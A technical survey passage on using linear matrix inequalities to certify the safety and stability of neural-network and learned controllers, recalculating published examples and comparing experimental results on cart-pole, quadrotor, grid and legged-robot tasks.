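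Jin and Lavaei tested this on a simulated formation of four aircraft, where each controller sees only the distances to its neighbours. A plain Lipschitz bound certified policies with constants up to 0.8. Adding information about which measurements each controller uses raised this to 1.2. Many slopes kept the same sign during training. With limits that allowed only a small slope of the opposite sign, the certified constant reached 2.5. For a model of the New England power grid, the three corresponding constants were 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1. The largest values hold only while the slopes keep their signs, which Jin and Lavaei observed but did not enforce.

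The training method enforces the Lipschitz limit by shrinking all the weight matrices whenever the network exceeds it. The learned policies had a control cost of 41.0 in the flight task, compared with 58.3 for the ordinary controller, and 23.9 on the grid, compared with 50.8. Without the limit, the grid policy at first performed slightly better, but after about 500 iterations it deteriorated and began to destabilize the system.

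Their aircraft model is valid for angles up to 90 degrees, and their grid model is valid for angle differences up to 60 degrees. Unlike Yin and colleagues' design, theirs has no second LMI that keeps the state in the region where the model is valid.

### Networks built to satisfy an LMI

A network that fails the test after training must be trained further and may fail again. Searching for the weights and the multipliers together is not a convex problem, because both factors of ΛW₀ are then unknown. A designer can instead write the weights as a function of free parameters, with the function chosen so that the weights satisfy the LMI for every parameter value. Ordinary gradient training on these parameters then always produces a certified network.

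For example, a single recurrent neuron whose state follows dx/dt = −x + tanh(ax + b) is contracting whenever a < 1, meaning that any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially. The parameterization a = 1 − e^θ produces every weight below 1, and only those, as θ ranges over the real numbers. In *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) derive such a parameterization for whole weight matrices. They tested it on image classification rather than control and reported competitive accuracy.

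Their LMIs use the fact that tanh and ReLU never decrease. Earlier conditions assumed only slopes between −1 and 1, which would require −1 < a < 1 for the single neuron. With slopes between 0 and 1, even a = −10 works. This advantage depends on continuous time, because the discrete neuron x⁺ = tanh(ax + b) contracts at a uniform rate only for |a| < 1 under either assumption.

Gokhale and colleagues also consider controllers that receive an estimate of the state from an observer, a program that reconstructs the state from incomplete measurements. They prove that if the plant contracts when the controller receives the true state, and the observer also contracts, the combined loop converges exponentially to its target, even if the plant is unstable without control. However, the estimation error adds to the bound on the command. With L = 10, an error of 0.1 can raise the bound from 8 to 9.

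In *Neural Robust Control on Lie Groups Using Contraction Methods*, Lo, Qian and Liu (2026) train a neural controller for a quadrotor together with a state-dependent matrix in place of P. This gives the proof more freedom than a single ellipsoid shape. But the matrix inequalities must hold at every state and under every disturbance, so satisfying them at the states sampled during training is not enough for a proof.

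### A network in the plant model

Engineers also use networks to model the plant. Shah and Cortés (2025), in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, consider models in which trained networks take the command as input and some of their outputs multiply the state. They treat x in a product such as xu as an unknown coefficient of u. If |x| ≤ 0.1, for example, xu lies between −0.1u and 0.1u. Solving an LMI then yields a nonlinear controller and an invariant ellipsoid inside the region where these limits hold.

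Their example has four states, two commands and ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 10 neurons. They give the allowed region as |x| ≤ 0.08 and the trace of Q for the certified ellipsoid as 0.1959. These numbers are inconsistent, because the trace of Q for an ellipsoid inside that ball is at most 4 × 0.08² = 0.0256. They would be consistent if 0.08 were the limit on |x|². The guarantee applies to the model that contains the networks, not to the exponential and rational functions that the networks approximate. The LMIs also set no limit on the command.

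### How the LMI grows

For a linear plant without uncertainty, the matrix of Yin and colleagues has one row for each state and one for each neuron, so two states and 64 neurons give 66 rows. The pendulum needs a few more because the constraints on its nonlinearity add signals. A network with ten layers of 100 neurons would need more than 1,000 rows. Factoring a dense matrix takes work proportional to the cube of its size, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the work in this step alone by about eight. In the bilinear models of Shah and Cortés, the number of uncertain signals also grows with the square of the number of states. With four states, two commands and 20 neurons per network, their general formulation has 428 such signals, of which 320 are products of a state and a neuron's output.

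Fazlyab and colleagues can reduce the number of unknowns by using one multiplier per layer, but this loosens the bound. The matrix stays the same size, but most of its blocks are zero because only neighbouring layers interact. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), researchers have split the problem into smaller ones and used iterative algorithms that need less computation, but these methods still scale much worse than multiplying norms.

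In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches by splitting the full condition and using fast Lipschitz estimates for part of it. The size of the remaining LMIs depends on the widths of the last two layers but not on the network's depth. Unlike a proof based on a single Lipschitz constant, these LMIs keep some information about how the network interacts with the plant. The result concerns pairs of trajectories, so the designer need not know the equilibrium, which a network's offsets can shift or remove.

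Some plants allow even smaller tests. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) deals with plants whose states, such as liquid levels in tanks, are never negative. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are lower and upper bounds on the gain of the whole network, and C selects the measurements that the network receives. The system is locally stable if the off-diagonal entries of A + BΣ₁C are nonnegative and the eigenvalues of A + BΣ₂C have negative real parts. Both matrices are the same size as A.

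### When the solver finds no solution

An LMI can be infeasible even when the trained network is safe. Suppose two neurons compute the command u = 10 tanh(x) − 10 tanh(x) for the plant x⁺ = 0.5x + u. The command is always zero, so the plant is stable from every state. But the LMI gives each neuron its own sector constraint, which allows one to respond fully while the other responds less. It therefore cannot certify stability beyond |x| of about 0.4, and with the global sector it has no solution.

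Jin and Lavaei prove that if their LMI for a linear plant has no solution, at least one policy in a larger class fails to stabilize the plant. In this class, each term that links a measurement to a command may vary independently within its limits. The failing policy need not be the trained one, or even have bounded slopes. Shah and Cortés cite a similar result for linear plants with networks and leave its extension to their bilinear models for future work.

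Better constraints can reduce the number of safe networks that fail the test, but no LMI can eliminate these failures entirely. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) proves that global stability of a linear plant under a ReLU network is undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. To show that a network is unsafe, a designer needs a trajectory that starts in the proposed safe set and leaves it, and an infeasible LMI does not provide one.

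## What the guarantee gives away, in recalculated examples

The guarantee from a feasible LMI may still be conservative. The commands may stay well below their limit, or the plant may remain safe when started from many states outside the ellipsoid. When a paper prints F and P, a reader can measure this conservatism by calculating the largest command and the extent of the ellipsoid from the two matrices.

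### A published gain for the cart and pole

Cao and colleagues print both matrices for their simulated cart and pole. The state is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The table compares the design's limit on each quantity with the largest value that quantity reaches over the ellipsoid, calculated from the published numbers.

| Quantity | Largest value in the ellipsoid | Limit in the design |
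|---|---|---|
| Model-based force | 20.0 N | 25 N |
| Pole angle | 0.800 rad | 0.8 rad |
| Cart position | 0.783 m | 0.9 m |
| Cart velocity | 3.00 m/s | none |
| Pole angular velocity | 4.79 rad/s | none |

The largest force in the ellipsoid is √(FP⁻¹F′), which is 20.0 newtons. It occurs when the pole leans by 0.49 radians and is falling at 1.0 radian per second, while the cart moves at 1.56 metres per second in the direction opposite to the lean. The action LMI with β = 0.002 would have allowed 22.4 newtons. The ellipsoid also extends beyond the range of ±4.5 radians per second that the same paper's parameter list gives for the angular velocity. An engineer who needs that limit has to add it to the LMIs.

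The actuator delivers up to 30 newtons, so the force reserved for the gain limits how much the network can add. Reserving the full 25 newtons for the gain leaves 5 for the network, and relying on β leaves 7.6. Using the recalculated maximum leaves about 10, without any change to the gain or the ellipsoid.

This share only ensures that the actuator can deliver the sum. Keeping the state in the ellipsoid is harder. Since √V obeys the triangle inequality, a network command v gives

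√V(x⁺) ≤ √α·√V(x) + |v|·√(B′PB)

in the linear model. Here √(B′PB) is 0.027 per newton, and α = 0.87 leaves a margin of 1 − √0.87, or 0.067. The ellipsoid is therefore invariant under any network whose force stays below about 2.5 newtons. For the other 7.5 newtons, safety depends on what the network has learned or on a backup controller.

The printed ellipsoid is also not the largest one that the LMIs allow. It reaches the angle limit but not the force or position limits, and the printed matrices meet the shrinkage condition with a small margin. A slightly larger entry for the position in Q would increase the volume without changing the angle or violating any constraint. The matrices are a valid certificate, but part of the loss comes from the computation rather than the method.

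The ellipsoid contains a pole angle of 0.8 radians only at particular velocities, with the pole already swinging back at 2.5 radians per second. If the cart is centred and everything is at rest, the condition x′Px ≤ 1 reduces to 28.27θ² ≤ 1, so the largest certified angle is 0.188 radians. For starts at rest, the ellipsoid certifies about 12 percent of all pairs of position and angle within the limits.

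Stepping the linear model forward with the same gain partly shows how many of the remaining starts are unsafe. When the pole starts from rest at 0.362 radians, the first command is 25 newtons and no later one is larger. The cart moves at most 0.40 metres, the pole swings to 0.34 radians on the other side, and both then settle. Along this direction, the ellipsoid certifies about half the range of starting angles that the gain can handle within its limits.

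### The corners of the box

Limits on single measurements form a box, and an ellipsoid cannot fill its corners. The largest ellipsoid inside an n-dimensional box occupies the fraction

πⁿᐟ² / (2ⁿ Γ(n/2 + 1))

of its volume, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The lengths of the sides do not matter, because stretching an axis stretches the box and the ellipsoid equally. The fraction is 79 percent for a square, 52 percent for a cube, 31 percent in four dimensions and 8 percent in six. For the ten state variables of the walking robot it is 0.25 percent.

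These percentages overstate the practical loss. Each measurement can still reach its limit within the ellipsoid when the others are zero, but the ellipsoid excludes combinations of large deviations. For example, if all six measurements deviate by the same share of their limits, that share can be at most 1/√6, or about 41 percent.

Some corners are also unsafe under any controller. Take a cart whose position p, velocity and acceleration must each stay between −1 and 1. At position 0.9, moving outward at velocity 1, it needs a distance of 0.5 to stop but has only 0.1. States from which it cannot stop in time make up 8 percent of the square of positions and velocities. The unit circle, the largest ellipse in the square, is invariant under the acceleration command u = −p. It contains 79 percent of the square but 86 percent of the states from which the cart can be kept safe.

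The commands lose volume in the same way, because a linear gain maps an ellipsoid of states to an ellipsoid of commands. The walking robot has six commands, so a linear gain can cover at most 8 percent of the action box's volume, even if each command reaches its limit. A neural network or a projection can also use the corners of the box.

### Contraction against size

In the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with |u| ≤ 0.2, no controller can hold a state beyond |x| = 1, where the growth equals the largest command. How much of this interval a linear gain certifies depends on the contraction factor α. The state must shrink to at most √α of its value at each step, so the weakest permitted gain has magnitude 1.2 − √α. This gain reaches the actuator limit at

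|x| = 0.2/(1.2 − √α).

| α | Weakest gain | Certified interval | Steps to shrink the state to a tenth | Tolerated mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | −0.21 | ±0.95 | 228 | 0.010 |
| 0.81 | −0.30 | ±0.67 | 22 | 0.067 |
| 0.64 | −0.40 | ±0.50 | 11 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | −0.70 | ±0.29 | 4 | 0.14 |

The last column shows the benefit of the smaller interval. At the edge, the model predicts that the state shrinks by the fraction 1 − √α, which is also the largest disturbance the interval can absorb. With α = 0.98, the plant can use almost the whole interval, but a mismatch of 0.02 could push it out.

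The published settings are towards the slow end of the range. Cao and colleagues chose factors of 0.95 for the cart and pole and 0.99 for the walking robot so that the LMIs for their backup controllers would always have a solution. The factor applies at each step to the square of the distance to the patch's centre, measured with the Lyapunov matrix. The backup stays in control for 10 steps. Since 0.99¹⁰ is 0.90, and the square root of 0.90 is 0.95, the robot's distance is guaranteed to fall by only 5 percent in that time. For the cart and pole, the guaranteed fall is 23 percent. The actual decline may be much faster.

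An allowance for model mismatch uses up contraction before the designer sees any of it. The cart-pole backup allows for κ = 0.02 and lets its Lyapunov matrix differ from the learned policy's by a factor of up to 1.1. With the best choice of the parameter that splits the cross term, the linear model must then satisfy the shrinkage condition with

(√0.95 − √0.022)² ≈ 0.68

instead of 0.95. In the one-state plant, the same change would reduce the certified interval from ±0.89 to ±0.54.

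### Conditions stricter than the proof needs

Some of the loss has no benefit in return. Mao and colleagues apply the same strict test to the state limits as to the action limits: I − CQC′ ≻ 0, where C is scaled so that each limit is 1. Suppose that

CQC′ = [ 0.9, 0.5 ; 0.5, 0.9 ].

Both diagonal entries are below 1, so the ellipse fits, but the test rejects it. An ellipse of this shape passes only if its area is at most 64 percent of what the limits allow.

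The condition also depends on how the engineer lists the limits. If |x| ≤ 1 is listed twice, perhaps because two people each added it, CQC′ becomes a matrix with Q in all four entries, and its larger eigenvalue is 2Q. Q must then be less than 1/2, and the certified interval shrinks from ±1 to ±0.71, although the requirement is the same. Writing one LMI per limit avoids both problems. Wabersich and Zeilinger write their state limits this way, as do Esmaeili and colleagues.

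How much a designer gains from the exact test depends on the plant. In the published cart-pole ellipsoid, position and angle are nearly uncorrelated, with an off-diagonal entry of 0.01 in the scaled matrix. That ellipsoid also fails the strict condition, but only by about a hundredth of a percent.

The condition on the starting state is more conservative. Mao and colleagues replace the exact LMI [ 1, x′ ; x, Q ] ≻ 0 with the requirement that Q exceed n times the diagonal matrix of the squared entries of x. The two conditions agree when Q is a multiple of the identity matrix and all entries of x have the same size. When only one entry is nonzero, the replacement permits a deviation 1/√n as large. For the cart and pole at rest, it would accept a pole angle of 0.094 radians instead of 0.188.

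A third example concerns the threshold ε at which the backup of Cao and colleagues takes over. To show that the backup's patch fits inside the safe state ellipsoid, their proof bounds the square of a sum by twice the sum of the squares. With their values χ = 0.25 for the patch's centre and η = 1.1 for the ratio of the Lyapunov matrices, this permits thresholds up to 0.73. The triangle inequality gives the condition

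√ε·(χ + (1 − χ)√η) ≤ 1,

which permits thresholds up to 0.93. They used 0.6. Some of the difference has to remain as a buffer between measurements.

### Letting the actuator saturate

The action LMI keeps the command within its limit throughout the ellipsoid, but some plants remain safe even when the actuator saturates. In the one-state plant with gain −0.4, the command reaches its limit of 0.2 at |x| = 0.5. At x = 0.9 the controller commands −0.36 and the actuator delivers only −0.2, but the state still moves inward, to 0.88. The state returns to the target from any starting point with |x| < 1.

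Lacerda and Silva, in *Safe control design for uncertain linear systems under input saturation*, include this behaviour in the LMIs. Let ψ be the delivered command minus the demanded command Fx, so that ψ is zero as long as the actuator does not saturate. The designer introduces a second matrix G of the same size as F and requires |(F − G)x| ≤ m in the ellipsoid, where m is the actuator's limit. For a single actuator it follows that

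ψ(ψ + Gx) ≤ 0.

To see why, suppose that the demanded command exceeds m. Then ψ = m − Fx is negative and ψ + Gx = m − (F − G)x is at least zero, so their product is at most zero. The same argument with the signs reversed covers commands below −m. This inequality, called the generalized sector condition, plays the same role as the sector constraint for a neuron, and the S-procedure combines it with the requirement that V decrease. With R = FQ and Z = GQ, the conditions are linear in the unknowns. The limit applies to R − Z instead of R, and setting Z to zero gives the ordinary limit on the command.

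The second example is a mass on a spring. The mass, stiffness and friction may each differ from their nominal values by up to 50 percent, so the family has eight models at its corners. The actuator's limit is 0.5, and the state must stay in the unit disc. Calculated from the published matrices, the input this gain would produce reaches 0.909 at the edge of the certified ellipse, 1.8 times the limit. Ruling out saturation with the same gain would require shrinking the ellipse to 55 percent of its width, or 30 percent of its area.

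If the solver is free to choose the gain, however, allowing saturation does not enlarge the ellipsoid. The sector condition permits ψ = −Gx, so the proof covers a plant that receives the command (F − G)x. In the example, F − G is (−0.135, −0.586). This gain makes the same ellipse invariant for all eight models, and its largest command there is 0.500, so it never saturates. The same argument applies to every solution of these LMIs.

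The benefit is a stronger response near the target. For the nominal mass and friction, F raises the effective friction coefficient from 1 to 2.05, while F − G raises it only to 1.59. Saturation-aware conditions also help when the gain already exists and the task is to find the region where it is safe.

Lacerda and Silva themselves call the ellipse conservative. It touches the unit circle in one direction and reaches 0.71 in the other. They suggest that using a single Lyapunov function for all eight models may be the cause. When the gain is given and the actuator does not saturate, their conditions allow a different Lyapunov matrix for each model. When the solver must also find the gain, it needs one common Q, because it recovers the gain from Q⁻¹ and the gain cannot depend on unknown parameters.

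These LMIs apply to continuous-time systems. They also fit poorly with a residual policy, because when the gain saturates the actuator, the network cannot push further in the same direction. A designer who wants to reserve 10 newtons for the network still has to limit the gain's command.

### Several ellipsoids

If one gain makes one ellipsoid invariant and a second gain makes another invariant, a controller that combines the gains can make the convex hull of the two ellipsoids invariant. Any state in the hull is a weighted average of two points, one from each ellipsoid. The controller applies each gain to the point from its ellipsoid and averages the two commands with the same weights. The next state is then the same weighted average of the two points' next states, each of which remains in its ellipsoid. If both commands lie in the action box, their average does too.

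For example, the ellipses x₁²/4 + x₂² ≤ 1 and x₁² + x₂²/4 ≤ 1 each have an area of 6.3, and their convex hull has an area of 9.7.

Esmaeili and colleagues relax the requirement further by no longer requiring each ellipsoid to be invariant. The gain for each ellipsoid has to move the state into the next one, and the gain for the last has to move it back into the first. They argue that requiring invariance of each tends to produce identical ellipsoids, which would remove the benefit. They also replace volume in the objective with reach along a chosen direction d, maximizing μ subject to [ 1, μd′ ; μd, Q ] ⪰ 0. A designer can use the same objective for a single ellipsoid. For the cart and pole, d could be the state at rest with a tilted pole, so the solver would enlarge the certified starting angle directly.

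Their numerical example does not show that several ellipsoids are necessary. The plant is

next x₁ = 0.2895x₁ − 0.0001x₂, next x₂ = −1.6012x₁ + 0.0295x₂ + u,

and the allowed states form a hexagon with corners at (3, 0), (0, 4), (−4, 4) and their mirror images through the origin. They report that an earlier method finds no solution and conclude that no single gain can keep the plant in the hexagon. But the gain u = 1.6012x₁ − 0.0295x₂ cancels everything in the second equation. The next x₂ is zero and x₁ shrinks to about 29 percent, so without noise every state in the hexagon moves into a copy of it scaled down to 39 percent.

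The largest single ellipse in the hexagon covers 89 percent of it and is invariant under the same gain. Three ellipsoids, which cover almost all of the hexagon, can therefore add at most 11 percentage points. The theorem does not limit the command, and the cancelling gain needs commands of up to 6.5. With an actuator limit below that, a single gain would certify less, and several gains could help more. A designer would then add one action LMI per ellipsoid.

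The controller becomes more complicated because it has to find which part of the hull contains the current state and then look up the gain for that part. To divide the hull, Esmaeili and colleagues solve a system of equations for every group of n ellipsoids, where n is the number of state variables. Three ellipsoids in two dimensions give three groups, but twenty ellipsoids in ten dimensions would give 184,756.

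### Updating the model

A fixed linear model has to cover the plant's behaviour in the whole ellipsoid. In the cart-pole equations that Cao and colleagues use, one newton gives an upright pole an angular acceleration of 2.35 radians per second squared, but a pole leaning 0.8 radians only 1.50, or 64 percent as much. The gain in the first calculation relies on the upright value everywhere.

Solving the LMIs again at the current state removes this error at the moment of the calculation. When the pole leans by 0.8 radians, the solver receives the rate 1.50 and can choose a gain and an ellipsoid for that state. In the backup design of Mao and colleagues, however, the model then stays fixed until the state returns to the learned policy's region. If the pole meanwhile moves from 0.8 to 0.47 radians, the true rate rises to 2.02, a third more than the model's value, and the bound on the mismatch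 still has to cover this change.

Re-solving also moves the proof from offline to run time, where the solver has to return a gain before the state leaves the region in which that gain is valid. Wan and Kothare's controller avoids this deadline by using precomputed nested ellipsoids, but its family of models stays fixed.

### Measuring the mismatch

Better knowledge of the plant relaxes the required contraction factor, which enlarges the certified region without requiring a change to the controller's form or the actuator. In the cart-pole backup, halving κ from 0.02 to 0.01 would relax the factor from 0.68 to 0.76. In the one-state plant, the same relaxation would widen the certified interval from ±0.54 to ±0.61.

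The method of Wabersich and Zeilinger gains less from measurements when they are farther apart. Its bound on x′Pd(x), where d is the unknown part of the plant's motion, includes a margin δL. Here δ is the largest distance to the nearest measurement, and L limits how fast x′Pd(x) can change. In their two-state example, δ is 0.15 and L is about 6.0, so the margin is about 0.9. The rate of change of V contains 2x′Pd(x), so the linear part of the design or a helpful d(x) has to offset about 1.8 at the boundary, where V = 1. In two dimensions, halving δ halves the margin but takes four times as many measurements.

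The number of measurements grows quickly with the number of states. A regular grid with δ = 0.15 over a box from −1 to 1 in each direction takes 100 points for two states, about 38,000 for four and about 24 million for six. The number can be smaller if the unknown dynamics depend on only a few states. In the five-car convoy, two cars accelerate in an unknown way, but each reacts only to its own speed and its distance from the car ahead. At the reported δ of 0.013, a square grid over the measured range would need about 7,700 points per car.

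Their second method replaces the limit L with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and a standard deviation for the unknown function at every state. The bound then allows for three standard deviations around the mean. It applies beyond the measured region but is wider there. In a simulation that started with data from a small square around the target, the program recomputed the safe set every 0.2 seconds while a learning algorithm controlled the plant. The set stopped growing after 2.5 seconds, and the safe controller overrode the learned commands three times.

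The larger region comes with a weaker guarantee. Three standard deviations cover 99.73 percent of the probability for one unknown function at one state. Wabersich and Zeilinger describe the resulting set as safe with the selected probability, but safety requires the bound to hold along the entire boundary at once and for every component of d. Even at a single state, the probability that two independent components both stay within their bounds is only 99.46 percent. A wider band can restore a joint guarantee, and they mention one for the version that uses a grid, but widening the band gives up some of the region gained from the data. The percentage also assumes that the Gaussian process describes the plant correctly, and the limits on commands and states in the LMIs do not check that assumption.

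## Experiments in simulation and on a walking robot

The proofs cover safety and stability but not performance, and they assume that the model mismatch stays within a bound. Experiments can measure performance and expose an assumption that fails on the actual plant. But each run covers only one starting state and one sequence of disturbances, so successful runs cannot replace a proof.

### The price of projection on five simulated plants

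Donti and colleagues tested their projection method on five simulated plants. Two have five states, three commands and randomly drawn matrices. The limit on the disturbance depends on the action in one of these but not in the other (D = 0). The other three plants are a cart and pole, a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, and a microgrid (a small power network with a diesel generator, a storage device and solar panels). Each episode lasts 200 time steps, or 2 to 10 seconds. Its cost is a quadratic function of the state and the command, summed over the episode.

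They trained the projected policy with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared it with "plain PPO", which trains the same network without the projection. The network adds its output to the robust linear gain from the LMI, so plain PPO produces a residual policy without a stability guarantee. Another policy was trained while an opponent disturbed the plant, but it has no proof of stability either.

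Each controller was tested under two kinds of disturbance, both within the limits that the proof allows. Normal disturbances are generated without regard to the controller's weaknesses. On the random plants, for instance, they come from a neural network with random weights. In an attack, a program searches for the disturbance that maximizes that controller's cost. Each cell in the table gives the average cost over 50 episodes under normal disturbances, followed by the cost under attack.

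| Plant | Robust linear gain | Projected PPO | Plain PPO | Trained against an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, D = 0 | 253 / 1009 | 33 / 2321 | 21 / unstable | 27 / unstable |
| Random, D ≠ 0 | 199 / 1900 | 80 / 1669 | 82 / unstable | 147 / unstable |
| Cart and pole | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 | 7.2 / 172.1 | 8.3 / 41.2 |
| Quadrotor | 13.8 / 64.8 | 8.3 / 26.5 | 7.7 / 137.6 | 12.2 / 63.1 |
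| Microgrid | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.91 | 0.61 / unstable | 0.67 / 2.17 |

Under normal disturbances, projected PPO had a cost 16 to 87 percent lower than that of the linear gain. The projection raised the cost relative to plain PPO by 57 percent on the first random plant, 17 percent on the cart and pole and 8 percent on the quadrotor. It made almost no difference on the other two plants.

Donti and colleagues call a controller unstable when its cost is orders of magnitude larger than the others'. By this definition, plain PPO became unstable under attack on three of the five plants. It did not become unstable on the other two, but its cost was about 11 times that of projected PPO on the cart and pole and about 5 times on the quadrotor.

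Projected PPO stayed stable on all five plants, but under attack it had a higher cost than the linear gain on two of them, the first random plant (2321 versus 1009) and the microgrid (8.91 versus 0.99). The guarantee allows this because it requires V to fall at a fixed rate, which limits how much the state adds to the cost but not how much the commands add. The network also learned to keep the cost low only under normal disturbances.

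How much this matters depends on how often attacks occur. On the first random plant, projected PPO has the lower average cost when attacks affect fewer than about 14 percent of episodes. On the microgrid, the threshold is about 1.5 percent.

How the network is trained also affects its cost under attack. Donti and colleagues trained a second projected policy with a planner that knew the true equations of the plant. On the cart and pole, this policy's cost under attack was 50.0, three times that of projected PPO, although both have the same guarantee. On the microgrid, the policy trained against an opponent had a quarter of projected PPO's cost under attack. A designer could combine the two methods by training a projected policy against an opponent.

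Donti and colleagues also tested the controllers with other models of the disturbance. On a plant that varies among three linear models, projected PPO had lower costs than the linear gain, both normally (10.2 against 19.2) and under attack (16.1 against 43.3), and plain PPO was unstable under attack. On a plant where only the disturbance's total energy is limited, no controller became unstable. The planner without projection had the lowest costs there, at 88 normally and 112 under attack. Projection raised these costs by about 30 percent, to 116 and 147, and its guarantee had no visible benefit in this test.

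### How strong the attacks were

An attack that makes a controller unstable demonstrates a real failure, but a controller that remains stable might still fail under a stronger attack. Every 10 steps, the attacking program uses gradient ascent to improve its disturbance over the next 40 steps. It can miss disturbances that cause damage later, and it can get stuck at a local maximum. The costs under attack are therefore lower bounds on the worst case.

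The proof rules out instability for the projected policies under every permitted disturbance, but only in continuous time, and the simulation holds each command for one time step. Donti and colleagues tried four step lengths between 0.005 and 0.05 seconds and chose one for each plant. They wanted steps short enough to approximate continuous time but long enough for the unprotected controllers to become unstable within an episode. Steps that long make the differences between controllers easier to see, but they also mean that the test conditions were chosen partly because the unprotected controllers would fail.

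On the cart and pole and the quadrotor, the proof also needs a valid bound on the error of the linear model. Donti and colleagues fitted this bound on a grid with 50 values per variable, so it may fail slightly between the grid points, as they acknowledge. For the cart and pole, they fitted it only for pole angles up to 0.2 radians and forces up to 10. The projection does not enforce this force limit, and the proof does not apply to larger forces. Every episode started with the pole within 0.1 radians of upright, so the test provides little evidence about larger deviations.

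Donti and colleagues also attacked the policies at many stages of training. The projected policies were stable throughout, whereas the unprotected ones became unstable early on. This agrees with the proof, which holds for any weights. Another method, which re-solves an LMI as the state changes, also has a proof of stability but became unstable on the quadrotor under attack. Donti and colleagues attribute this to numerical errors.

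### Backup controllers on a simulated cart and pole

In 2024, Cao and colleagues tested whether a backup controller can protect a policy that has to adapt to a new plant. They trained a residual policy for a cart and pole with random forces and a range of friction values, then moved it to a simulator with friction outside that range, which stood in for a real plant. In this simulator, they compared the trained policy without further learning, the same policy as it kept learning without a backup, and the full design with the backup.

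To test safety early in learning, they took the policies after two, three, four and five episodes of at most 50 seconds each and plotted runs from three starting states. The state always stayed in the safe state ellipsoid with the backup, but left it in both versions without the backup. In five training runs with different random seeds, the policy with the backup also learned faster and more steadily.

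The backup's equations omit friction, so all friction counts as model mismatch. Its proof assumes a bound on this mismatch, but the published plots show only the states, so a reader cannot tell whether the bound held or the plant stayed safe even though the mismatch exceeded it. The test also did not include the backup on its own, so it does not separate the learned policy's contribution from the linear controller's.

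In 2025, Mao and colleagues used a cart and pole to test what a learned policy learns to do without its backup. They switched the backup off in the 5th and 50th episodes of learning and ran the policy from five random starting states. In the 5th episode, the policy already kept the cart and pole within their limits. By the 50th, it also brought them much closer to the target, and the backup rarely had to intervene when they switched it back on.

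In another test, 10 percent of the training took place in an environment very different from the rest. Mao and colleagues then ran the trained policies in that environment without a backup. The policy trained on more of the backup's examples whenever V was high stayed safe more reliably than one trained on examples drawn at random from a single store.

These results concern the learning method, not the proof for the backup. The printed settings for this cart and pole satisfy the inequalities of the patch theorem, unlike those for the robots. But as with the robots, the LMIs have no solution. Here √n·η is 1.4 for the four state variables and would have to be below θ = 0.5.

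### Rough terrain in simulation

Mao and colleagues also compared six methods on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The robot had to pass four waypoints on ground that changed from flat to uneven, with movable stones, trees and patches of ice. Every method planned the route with the same kind of navigation program. The researchers tested the policies after 4,500 training episodes.

| Method | Waypoints reached | Outcome | Time | Energy |
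|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a Lyapunov-based reward | 0 | fell | – | – |
| Residual policy | 1 | collided | – | – |
| Runtime assurance | 2 | fell | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | 2 | collided | – | – |
| Backup controller alone | 4 | finished | 55.5 s | 26,818 J |
| Learned policy with backup | 4 | finished | 45.3 s | 21,742 J |

Only the two methods with the new backup finished the course. One of them was the backup alone, so the robot did not need the learned policy to finish. Adding the learned policy reduced the time by 18 percent and the energy by 19 percent. It reduced the average power by less than 1 percent, so almost all of the energy saving came from finishing sooner.

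Runtime assurance and neural Simplex also switch to a model-based controller when the learned policy becomes unsafe, but their model stays fixed, while the new backup updates its model. In a separate test on ground with random stones, Mao and colleagues' backup did not keep the robot safe when its model was fixed. Updating the model may therefore explain much of the difference between the last two rows of the table and the two above them.

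The outcomes are only indirectly related to the LMIs. The robot's state contains only its height, orientation and velocities, not its horizontal position, so no ellipsoid in this space can rule out a collision. Avoiding obstacles depends on the planned route and how closely the robot follows it. The height limit also has little effect, because it allows deviations of 0.6 metres and a Go2 stands only about 0.4 metres tall. The paper reports one outcome for each method, without the number of runs or the spread, so a lucky or unlucky run could have changed the ranking of the methods.

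### Hard and smooth switching

In 2026, Cao and colleagues compared the design that smoothly mixes the learned and safe commands with other methods on four simulated tasks, repeating the training with five random seeds for each. The tasks are balancing a pole on a cart, regulating blood glucose with insulin, flying a quadrotor to a goal, and steering a four-legged robot over uneven ground. The hard switch and the smooth mixture use the same linear gain and the same Lyapunov matrix, both from an LMI. Each table cell gives the average return, for which higher is better, followed by the average number of safety violations.

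| Method | Cart and pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 478.6 / 74.4 | −155.0 / 24.4 | 0.6 / 2,437 | 602 / 1,896 |
| Residual policy | 477.6 / 16.4 | −503.3 / 47.8 | 0.4 / 1,259 | 1,494 / 523 |
| Projection | 448.2 / 43.8 | −143.4 / 13.4 | 132 / 877 | 13 / 17,502 |
| Hard switch | 384.5 / 0 | −124.0 / 0 | 17.5 / 50 | 1,881 / 0.2 |
| Smooth mixture | 477.7 / 0 | −131.2 / 0 | 741 / 0 | 2,015 / 0 |

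The smooth mixture was the only method without a violation on any task. Its returns showed the clearest advantage on the quadrotor. On the four-legged robot, the returns of the smooth mixture and the hard switch differed by 135, but their standard deviations over the five seeds were 758 and 462, so the difference may be due to chance. The hard switch did slightly better on the glucose task.

The projection results are weak evidence about projection in general, because the version tested restricts how fast the state may approach each safety limit and does not use a Lyapunov matrix from an LMI. Cao and colleagues report that its constraints often had no solution near the boundary and that more tuning might have improved its performance.

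The hard switch is more informative, because it averaged 50 violations per seed on the quadrotor even though its safe controller came from an LMI. The state may have moved far past the switching threshold within one time step, or the linear model may have been too inaccurate, since the LMI does not account for mismatch. The published numbers do not distinguish between these two causes. Bringing in the safe command earlier, as the smooth mixture does, helps in either case. Cao and colleagues also varied the threshold and found that switching later allowed more exploration but led to more violations.

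A further experiment helps to explain the difference in return. The safe controller always steers the cart towards position 0, but Cao and colleagues gave the learned policy targets at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 metres, so the two controllers conflict at the two farther targets. Under the hard switch, the share of interventions fell at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, while the critic's errors grew. Under the smooth mixture, the policy continued to rely less and less on the safe controller.

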